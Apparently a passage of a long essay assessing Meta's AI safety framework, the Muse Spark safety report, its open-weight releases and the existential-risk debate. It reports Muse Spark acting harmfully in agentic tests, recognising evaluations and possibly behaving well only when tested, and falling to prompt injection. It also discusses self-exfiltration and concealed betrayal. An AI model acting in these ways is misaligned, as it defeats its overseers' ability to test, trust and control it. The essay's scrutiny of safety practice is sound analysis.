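| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
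| High | The model helps significantly but not enough to carry out a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | No significant help | Release | No substantial contribution | Deploy |

Meta announced that the update "strengthens the standards and safeguards" for its most capable models. This is true of the triggers, which are now easier to meet. A model can count as high risk even if a competitor's model offers the same help, and the hacking scenario now requires only a network with typical security, whereas the 2025 version specified the best available.

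The actions are weaker, at least in their wording. The change at the high level is small, since staff also had to reduce the risk to moderate under the 2025 framework. The change at the critical level matters more, because Meta may now continue development if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it defines as moderate or lower. Meta also admits that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a development team has to work with the weights. In practice, development would probably have to pause anyway. The conditions can still be reconciled with the Seoul commitments, but Meta no longer says plainly that it will stop.

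The second version gives numbers for the hacking example. Meta first gives the model simple challenges, each with a single target and few defenses, and measures how likely it is to solve one at least once in ten tries. If the result is below 75% in every category, the model counts as moderate or lower, and Meta does not need to test it further. The bar for further testing is fairly low, since a model that solves a challenge in only 13% of its tries has a 75% chance of at least one success in ten (1 minus 0.87 to the tenth power).

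A model that reaches 75% is provisionally high risk, and Meta may not deploy it before testing whether it can carry out realistic attacks. It remains high risk if, for example, it takes over a simulated corporate network at least once in ten tries without setting off any alarms. Meta can then add safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on use, and test the system again. If the risk falls to moderate, Meta can deploy the model.

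The condition about alarms may make the model look safer than it is. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who were succeeding through familiar weaknesses, and an alarm is little use to an organization where nobody is watching for it. Meta gives this threshold as an example, so its testers could also count attacks that set off alarms.

Loss of control is now the third kind of risk in the framework. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and cannot regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems with significant real-world impact. It tests for early signs that developers can no longer tell before release whether a model is safe, or can no longer monitor it in use. A model gets closer scrutiny if, for instance, it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. At the next stage,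 Meta checks whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer, or can recognize when it is being tested and behave well only for that reason.

This covers much of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but treats it as a problem to measure and manage. Meta left some of these risks for further research, including models that copy their own weights to other machines or gather computing power and money for themselves. Meta considers the tests for such an escape too immature to set thresholds.

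The framework also names the two people who assign the risk level and approve releases, chief AI officer Wang and a director of alignment and risk who works under Wang. That is better than an anonymous leadership team, because the public knows whom to blame. But Wang also runs the lab that builds the models and is judged on what it releases. Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report violations, anonymously if they wished and with protection against retaliation. Reports would go to Meta's internal governance staff and to the same two people, who may have made the decision an employee is complaining about.

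### The Muse Spark safety report

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model of its new family, one day after the date on the new framework, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. The delay didn't break the framework, under which such reports need only appear "in a timely manner", but millions of people could use the model before outsiders had the full evidence that it was safe.

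According to the report, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards. The model did well enough on tests of dangerous knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. Meta then added refusals, systems to deter repeated misuse, and monitoring for suspicious patterns over time, and lowered the rating to moderate. On one set of hazardous biology questions, the deployed system refused or answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons until a future deployment required it.

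Muse Spark was worse at hacking than its competitors. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in the public set Cybench on the first try, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Meta rated the risk from its hacking ability as moderate even without safeguards.

The results on loss of control are less reassuring. In the Agentic Misalignment test, which checks whether a model acting on its own does harmful things, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar rate, 51.4%, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept, so Muse Spark passed by 2.3 percentage points. Meta published this limit the day before it launched the model. Outsiders can't tell why Meta chose 50%, or whether it did so before it had the results.

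Muse Spark was also easier to trick than most of its rivals. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. In one test, these attacks worked 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark and at most 3% of the time against the other three models. Meta points out that its assistant did not yet have the access to users' other tools that would make such attacks most dangerous.

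The most important outside finding came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. It found that Muse Spark identified tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. This makes good results harder to trust, since the model may behave well because it has detected a test. In Meta's follow-up, 19.8% of samples from public tests included statements that the model might be undergoing a test, compared with 2% of samples from Meta's own tests. Meta found that this awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. It also conceded that such tests could not rule out a model capable of making the whole evaluation look credible.

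Meta deserves credit for publishing a finding that undermines its own evidence. Outside help in the rest of the report was more limited. An external team of human red teamers found a handful of ways around the model's safeguards, and Meta blocked most of them before launch. Meta also used a test for harmful tendencies developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. But Meta's own scientists ran the test, so it was not an outside check.

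The report gives no figures for ordinary content safety, which covers the kind of failure that got Meta's chatbots into trouble in 2025. Meta says only that the assistant met internal standards, which it set partly by looking at competitors' systems. Meta publishes how often Muse Spark refuses questions about biological weapons, but the report has no comparable number for how it responds to a suicidal teenager. This difference supports the idea that Meta treats severe risks more rigorously than everyday ones, or at least more openly.

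Meta has kept publishing such reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and gives it the same risk ratings. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also describes interviews in which staff asked the model for feedback on its training.

### Away from open weights and partly back

Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the new family would include open models. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a fairly small open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release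 the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Chen (2026) treated the release as a change of direction in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. But Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta now seems to be opening some models and holding back the best, which is more cautious than releasing everything and also protects what it has to sell.

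Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It therefore comes from the same line as the model that Meta had rated high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Some of the safeguards that lowered that rating, such as monitoring users over time, run on Meta's machines, and people who download the weights don't have to use them. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which users may be able to undo by fine-tuning. Meta did not test for malicious fine-tuning in April because users did not have the weights, but in October it released the model with support for fine-tuning.

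The framework covers this problem by requiring Meta, before an open release, to consider attackers who retrain the model and to do some retraining of its own to find out how dangerous the model could become. Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the framework's thresholds. It published detailed results in the model card, but on release day the full evaluation report was still only due "soon". The delay matters more than it would for a chatbot because Meta cannot recall the weights.

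Independent researchers can at least retrain Muse Spark Open and see for themselves whether it still refuses, but so can people with worse intentions.

### Europe and the states

Meta has been less willing to accept commitments written by others. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

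Meta already had a safety framework by then, so it is unlikely to have objected to writing one. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models are also expected to send their frameworks and safety reports to a regulator. The act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code. Releasing model weights does not exempt Meta from the strictest duties because, as Constantin notes, the exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

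Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI in the United States and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited by Platformer. Meta may sincerely believe that dozens of different state laws would be unworkable, but this much spending is hard to reconcile with the view that its framework shows a general willingness to be held to account. Meta can interpret and rewrite the rules it has accepted by itself, and it has resisted several that would not give it that control.

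### What outside graders measure

The best-known outside grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose head, Anthony Aguirre, criticized Zuckerberg's manifesto. Its staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety, and a panel of independent experts uses it to assign letter grades. Meta got an F in the first edition in December 2024, the lowest grade of the six companies. It rose to a D in July 2025, ranking fifth of seven companies, and got another D that December. The July panel gave Meta an F for existential safety, where no company scored above a D.

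Meta did better in a July 2025 rating by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how companies manage risk. Meta scored 22%, behind Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33%, but slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. SaferAI considered all of them weak. The two ratings rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order, partly because the index also covers matters such as current harms, where Meta's record is poor.

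Both organizations rely heavily on what companies publish. Meta's first grade came two months before its framework, and the improvement afterwards may reflect changes in its paperwork more than changes in its models. A company that does careful work in private can get a bad grade, as can one that does not answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute also wants a pause in advanced AI, and its graders have included LeCun's critic Stuart Russell. People who share LeCun's views would not consider the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence a failing. The institute's bias would lower every company's grade for existential safety, but it does not explain why Meta ranked below Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2025 grades also predate Meta's second framework and the Muse Spark report, which address some of the graders' complaints.

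A published commitment has some value even if nobody enforces it. The 50% limit lets readers see how close Muse Spark came to failing. Employees who want to delay a release can now cite a rule the company has adopted, which the lawyers who objected to LLaMA apparently could not do.

But Meta writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, and it has promised public reports only for models it releases. The public may therefore never learn about a model Meta holds back, which is when a commitment requires the company to give something up. If Meta published the test results behind the delay of its Muse agent, outsiders could check whether the rules had changed a decision it would otherwise have made for commercial reasons.

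## Whether disbelief in existential risk explains the episodes

Meta's safety framework of February 2025 left out loss of control, but the April 2026 version included it. Between the two, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, who takes that danger seriously. This suggests that how careful a company is depends on what its leaders believe about extinction, and some pessimists explain Galactica, LLaMA and the chatbot rules the same way. Supporters of open research and critics of AI's present harms have other explanations.

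### Three explanations

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 about AI leaders who disdain all talk of safety. The worry is that people don't prepare for a disaster they consider absurd. Someone who has laughed for years at warnings about superintelligence may not listen to warnings about a chatbot either, so Meta's record looks like the same habit at lower stakes. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives older examples of experts who persuaded themselves there was no danger. One is Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded gasoline, who insisted the lead was safe and got lead poisoning from it.

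Supporters of open research think the alarm over these episodes needs more explanation than Meta's conduct. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) introduces LeCun's keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week and concludes from it that fears about AI have been exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives. On this view, it was normal scientific practice for the Galactica team to run an experiment and publish the model's error rates, and for FAIR to share LLaMA with other scientists.

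That is a good defense of the Galactica paper and of giving LLaMA to Stanford, but a poor one of a demo that LeCun told the public would write papers, or of Meta's loss of control, within a week, over weights it had chosen to restrict. It does not apply to the chatbot rules, because the people who wrote them were not doing research.

Critics who focus on present harms point to the chatbots. *Why Did Meta’s AI Policy Let Chatbots Have ‘Sensual’ Conversations With Kids?* (Silverman, 2025) has the subheading "Forget the AI apocalypse: chatbots are already wreaking havoc". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had earlier said of the talk about extinction that "ghost stories are contagious" (quoted by OODA Loop). These critics blame the pursuit of engagement. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, citing Reuters, reports that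 Zuckerberg directed his team to make the chatbots maximally engaging. This is somewhat stronger than the account from Horwitz's sources, who described a complaint that the chatbots were boring.

In *Meta's AI Companion Policy Is Outrageous*, Mock (2025) argues that Meta will truly change its policy only when the law requires it. Meta has made some changes before then, but under outside pressure. It deleted the passages on children after a reporter's questions and suspended teenagers' access to AI characters days before a trial.

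Meta's desire for engagement is the best explanation for the chatbot guidelines, since employees linked the two. But it can't explain Galactica or LLaMA, which Meta did not build to keep people on Facebook.

### What disbelief could cause

Suppose delaying a release by three months would cost a company $500 million. Its leaders see a 1% chance that releasing on time will lead to a $10 billion lawsuit. A delay that removed this risk would be worth $100 million, so they don't delay. Leaders of another company make the same estimate but also see a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, which they would pay $10 trillion to avoid. A delay that also removed this risk would be worth another $10 billion to them, so they wait.

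Nobody, including Yudkowsky, thinks a chatbot that flirts with teenagers could cause human extinction, so leaders who fear extinction from AI and leaders who dismiss it have the same reasons to fix the chatbot. The same is true of Galactica's invented references. Disbelief in existential risk removes a reason for care only where a catastrophe is possible, so it removed none in these two episodes.

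The direct effect of disbelief should therefore appear in decisions about severe risks, and Meta's frameworks are the best evidence of it. The company called some dangers theoretical while LeCun was its chief scientist, and began testing for loss of control after Wang arrived. But its models were also much stronger by 2026, so even an unworried company would have had more to test.

LLaMA falls somewhere in between. The model itself was not a catastrophic risk, but releasing it helped establish a habit of wide release that might become one. In the published account of the internal argument, Meta's lawyers and policy staff talked about misuse, regulators and blame. Executives who feared extinction might also have asked how the company would know when to stop releasing models widely, and disbelief may well explain why nobody seems to have pressed that question.

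To explain the other two episodes, pessimists need the broader claim that people who dismiss warnings about extinction also tend to dismiss other warnings. If that is true, the people at Meta who dismissed existential risk should have been the careless ones.

### Who was careless inside Meta

LeCun's record is consistent with the claim that disbelief in existential risk explains the episodes. He dismissed existential risk, promoted Galactica and pushed for the release of LLaMA. But he also believed in open research for its own sake, and that would have led him to the same decisions.

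Clegg does not fit this explanation, because he played down existential risk in public yet objected inside the company to sexualized companions. He could see that parents would be angry without a theory of superintelligence. The heads of safety, Davis and Sinha, objected to romantic characters with underage personas because the characters sexualized minors, and that objection did not require such a theory either. The published emails do not show what either of them thought about extinction. The care that Meta's staff showed seems to have come from ordinary concerns about children, the law and the company's reputation.

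LeCun is also an unlikely source of the chatbot rules, since he had no authority over the product group, and Meta's executives did not treat his opinions as instructions. In June 2023 he predicted that large language models would be a passing fad, according to Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. Two years later, in an interview summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he called them a dead end because they lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. Meta meanwhile spent billions of dollars on them, and it was turning toward more powerful ones when he confirmed his departure in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

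A company may still adopt a scientist's opinion if doing so is easy, even if it ignores another that would mean abandoning its main product. LeCun's scorn for "doomers" could have spread through Meta in this way, but no published document connects it with the chatbot team, and Zuckerberg had independently been scornful since at least 2017.

### OpenAI, xAI and the professed believers

Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If such a belief made a company careful in general, OpenAI should have avoided the kind of trouble Meta got into over child safety.

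On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over harm to its users, including minors. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta. The states allege that OpenAI advertised its product as safe when it was harmful, and that the product's flattery and imitation of human emotion kept people talking and made them dependent. They also say that the company should have known of the dangers from whistleblowers, but rushed releases with too little testing. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

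These are allegations, and the eight lawsuits are not independent of each other, because the states share the same lawyers and large parts of the complaints are identical. OpenAI told Levy that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks, and that teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average is compatible with a small number of teenagers spending hours a day on it, and the states are worried about those teenagers.

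Even so, Meta and OpenAI had similar troubles and responded in similar ways. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, around the time Meta promised to retrain its chatbots in 2025, OpenAI promised parental controls and said it would send conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which follow mental-health guidelines better.

The lawsuits are also evidence against the claim that discussing extreme risks distracts from present harms. The states' complaints cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The same lawyers can evidently pursue harm to teenagers and loss of control over AI in one case. The two concerns may still compete for newspaper space and research money, and the lawsuits can't show whether they do.

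Elon Musk's company xAI is a second example. Musk had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he founded xAI. In 2025 the company instructed its chatbot, Grok, to assume that users were adults and that "teenage" does not necessarily mean underage, although the app carried a 12+ label. Zvi's *AI #132 Part 2* reproduces these instructions, which also prohibited sexual material about children, including fiction. Like Meta's standards, they firmly banned the worst content but worded the surrounding rules permissively.

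xAI's safety framework of the same year looks no stricter than Meta's. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety work, objected in a post that Zvi quotes that even a perfect score would not rule out the most worrying case, a model that behaves honestly so that people will trust it and secretly pursues its own goals. Meta later gave the same figure, 50%, as an example of the highest rate of harmful behavior it would accept on a different test. Musk's fear of AI did not lead xAI to a noticeably stricter limit.

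Belief in existential risk may affect a company's work on severe risks more than its everyday products. Outside graders rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Meta, mostly based on what the companies publish about severe risks. That is what one would expect if the belief gives leaders a reason to prepare for catastrophe but not to make chatbots kinder.

In a post reproduced by Zvi, Deb Raji, who studies the accountability of AI companies, asks whether the commercial incentives and the capital needed make it impossible for anyone to build AGI safely. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to do so, Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI, and Safe Superintelligence's trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Commercial pressure would affect believers and disbelievers in existential risk alike. Something like this explains more of Meta's record than disbelief does, because Meta hurried Galactica, LLaMA and the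 companions out for competitive or commercial reasons. The explanation is hard to test, though, because no frontier lab is free of commercial pressure and able to serve as a comparison.

Belief in existential risk can even make people hurry. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI because he did not want to make the Terminator real. Then he decided that it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. The computer scientist Cal Newport distrusts believers for a similar reason. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he accuses Anthropic employees of implying that they would risk a "digital holocaust" for their vision of the future, and concludes that nobody can expect such people to act reasonably. Zuckerberg makes a milder version of the point in the essay that Meta published in August 2026,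 writing that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future".

### Whether the believers believe it

Yudkowsky and Soares know that many people building AI admit the danger, and they do not treat disbelief as the whole explanation. They think people in the field have become used to extreme risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's figure is at least 10,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse.

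They also suspect that many executives accept the argument without feeling it, just as someone can know the statistics on car crashes and still text while driving. In their view, AI company founders are a self-selected group, because the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and those who did had found a way to convince themselves that all would be well.

A Platformer columnist offers some support for this explanation, writing that most of the chief executives he talks to cannot even imagine superintelligence causing significant job losses, let alone anything worse. But Giella reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Coxon worked among those developers, and his resignation makes the warning harder to dismiss as insincere.

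Explaining carelessness by disbelief in existential risk becomes circular if every careless act by OpenAI counts as proof that its leaders never really believed in the risk, because then no company could be a counterexample. A fair test would have to measure belief separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain, perhaps by what leaders gave up for safety before anyone was watching.

### The pessimists' best replies

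Pessimists can accept all of this and still argue that disbelief is dangerous, because it removes one motive for care and the other motives eventually fail. Zuckerberg (2026) relied on those other motives in the September post declining to join a slowdown. He cited pressure from customers and wrote that AI companies "face significant liability if their models cause harm".

Liability can discourage a company from harming a few thousand customers. But a company can't lose more in court than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, making the disaster a hundred times bigger doesn't raise the company's expected cost. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody can sue or switch to a competitor. For the worst outcomes, the only motives left for caution are the leaders' own conviction that the outcome is possible and rules that somebody else enforces. Meta's leaders resist most of those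 rules, so their convictions matter more than they would at a well-regulated company.

The pessimists also point to the staff who lost the arguments. A chatbot flirting with children is about the easiest harm to recognize, and Davis and Sinha could describe it in a sentence that any parent or senator would understand. Employees reportedly still could not get parental controls. An engineer who suspects that a new model is hiding its abilities might have only a few odd transcripts, no victims, and a colleague with an innocent explanation, while waiting would give a competitor three months. Managers who overruled Davis and Sinha could overrule that engineer more easily, because the engineer's case would be weaker.

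Meta's defenders can answer that people listen more carefully when lives are at stake. This has some support, because Meta measured how Muse Spark handled questions about biological weapons and added safeguards before release. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that large companies have extra competence that they use only for important matters. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives the example of bank passwords. The man who wrote the official American guidelines recommending short gibberish passwords with capitals and symbols apologized for the mistake in 2017, but banks with many security experts still required such passwords in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a company looks incompetent at something that isn't central to its profits, it often is incompetent at it.

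The example is a little unfair to banks, which refund many victims of fraud and may not lose much from bad passwords. Anesthesia, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note, is a better example. By the 1950s, it killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors studied the problem extensively, but they had become used to it, and the rate barely moved for more than two decades. Then they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and the death rate eventually fell by a factor of about a hundred.

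Every anesthetist believed that patients could die, so disbelief does not explain the deaths. The example supports the pessimists' worry about habit but weakens the claim that disbelief explains Meta's episodes. It also gives some reason for hope, because the doctors improved. But they had thousands of deaths to learn from, and the pessimists worry that a superintelligence would not allow a second attempt.

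### Which failure would matter in a stronger system

Galactica, LLaMA and the chatbots went wrong in different ways, and we can learn more from some than from others about a system that could do catastrophic harm.

| Failure | Who foresaw trouble | Could Meta undo it? | Counterpart in a far stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling (Galactica) | The team, which had measured the invented references | Mostly, by taking down the demo | A developer trusts its safeguards more than its tests justify |
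| Loss of custody (LLaMA) | Legal and policy staff, who feared misuse | No | A thief, or the system itself, copies the weights |
| A permissive rule (chatbots) | Senior safety and policy staff, who objected to related features | Yes, though not for users already harmed | Reviewers accept behavior that they should treat as a warning |

Overselling is the least worrying of these problems. Users noticed Galactica's faults within hours because anyone who knew the subject could check an answer. A system that knew more than its users would be much harder to check, but the danger then would come from bad tests rather than overselling.

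LLaMA's consequences are the most similar, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Its cause was different, since Meta had chosen to share the files widely, whereas a company would presumably keep a model it considered dangerous on its own machines.

The permissive rule is the most troubling parallel, even though flirting has nothing to do with extinction, because it concerns how a company decides what counts as a fault. Reviewers following Meta's standards who saw a chatbot flirt with a child would have found that the document allowed it and taken no action. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine something similar at an AI company whose young model keeps telling its operators that it will betray them once it is more capable. The staff conclude that alarmists' writings have contaminated the training data, and they train the model to stop saying it. They mean no harm and are following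 a reasonable-sounding rule, but the model learns to hide what it would do.

The parallel is about procedure, and it breaks down when harm is irreversible. Meta could delete the passages and retrain the chatbots. A company can make a fair number of mistakes if it can correct them, but if it can't, it has to get every important decision right. If it wrongly overrules its safety staff in one decision out of ten, it has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of getting through 20 such decisions without a mistake. At one in a hundred, the chance is 82%. These figures assume the decisions are independent, which they are not when the same few executives make them all.

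Nobody knows which of those rates is closer to Meta's, because people picked these three episodes for going badly, and nobody has counted the decisions that went well.

The chatbot rules came to light because a reporter obtained the document. Because Meta had not revised them earlier, Senator Markey concluded that it has no regard for child safety. Whether or not he is right, the correction depended heavily on someone outside the company. Reviewers' instructions for an unreleased model are less likely to reach a reporter, and the public has no transcripts to compare them with. Zuckerberg says Meta already works with independent evaluators in several areas. They could catch a bad rule of this kind if Meta let them read its reviewers' instructions as well as test the finished model.
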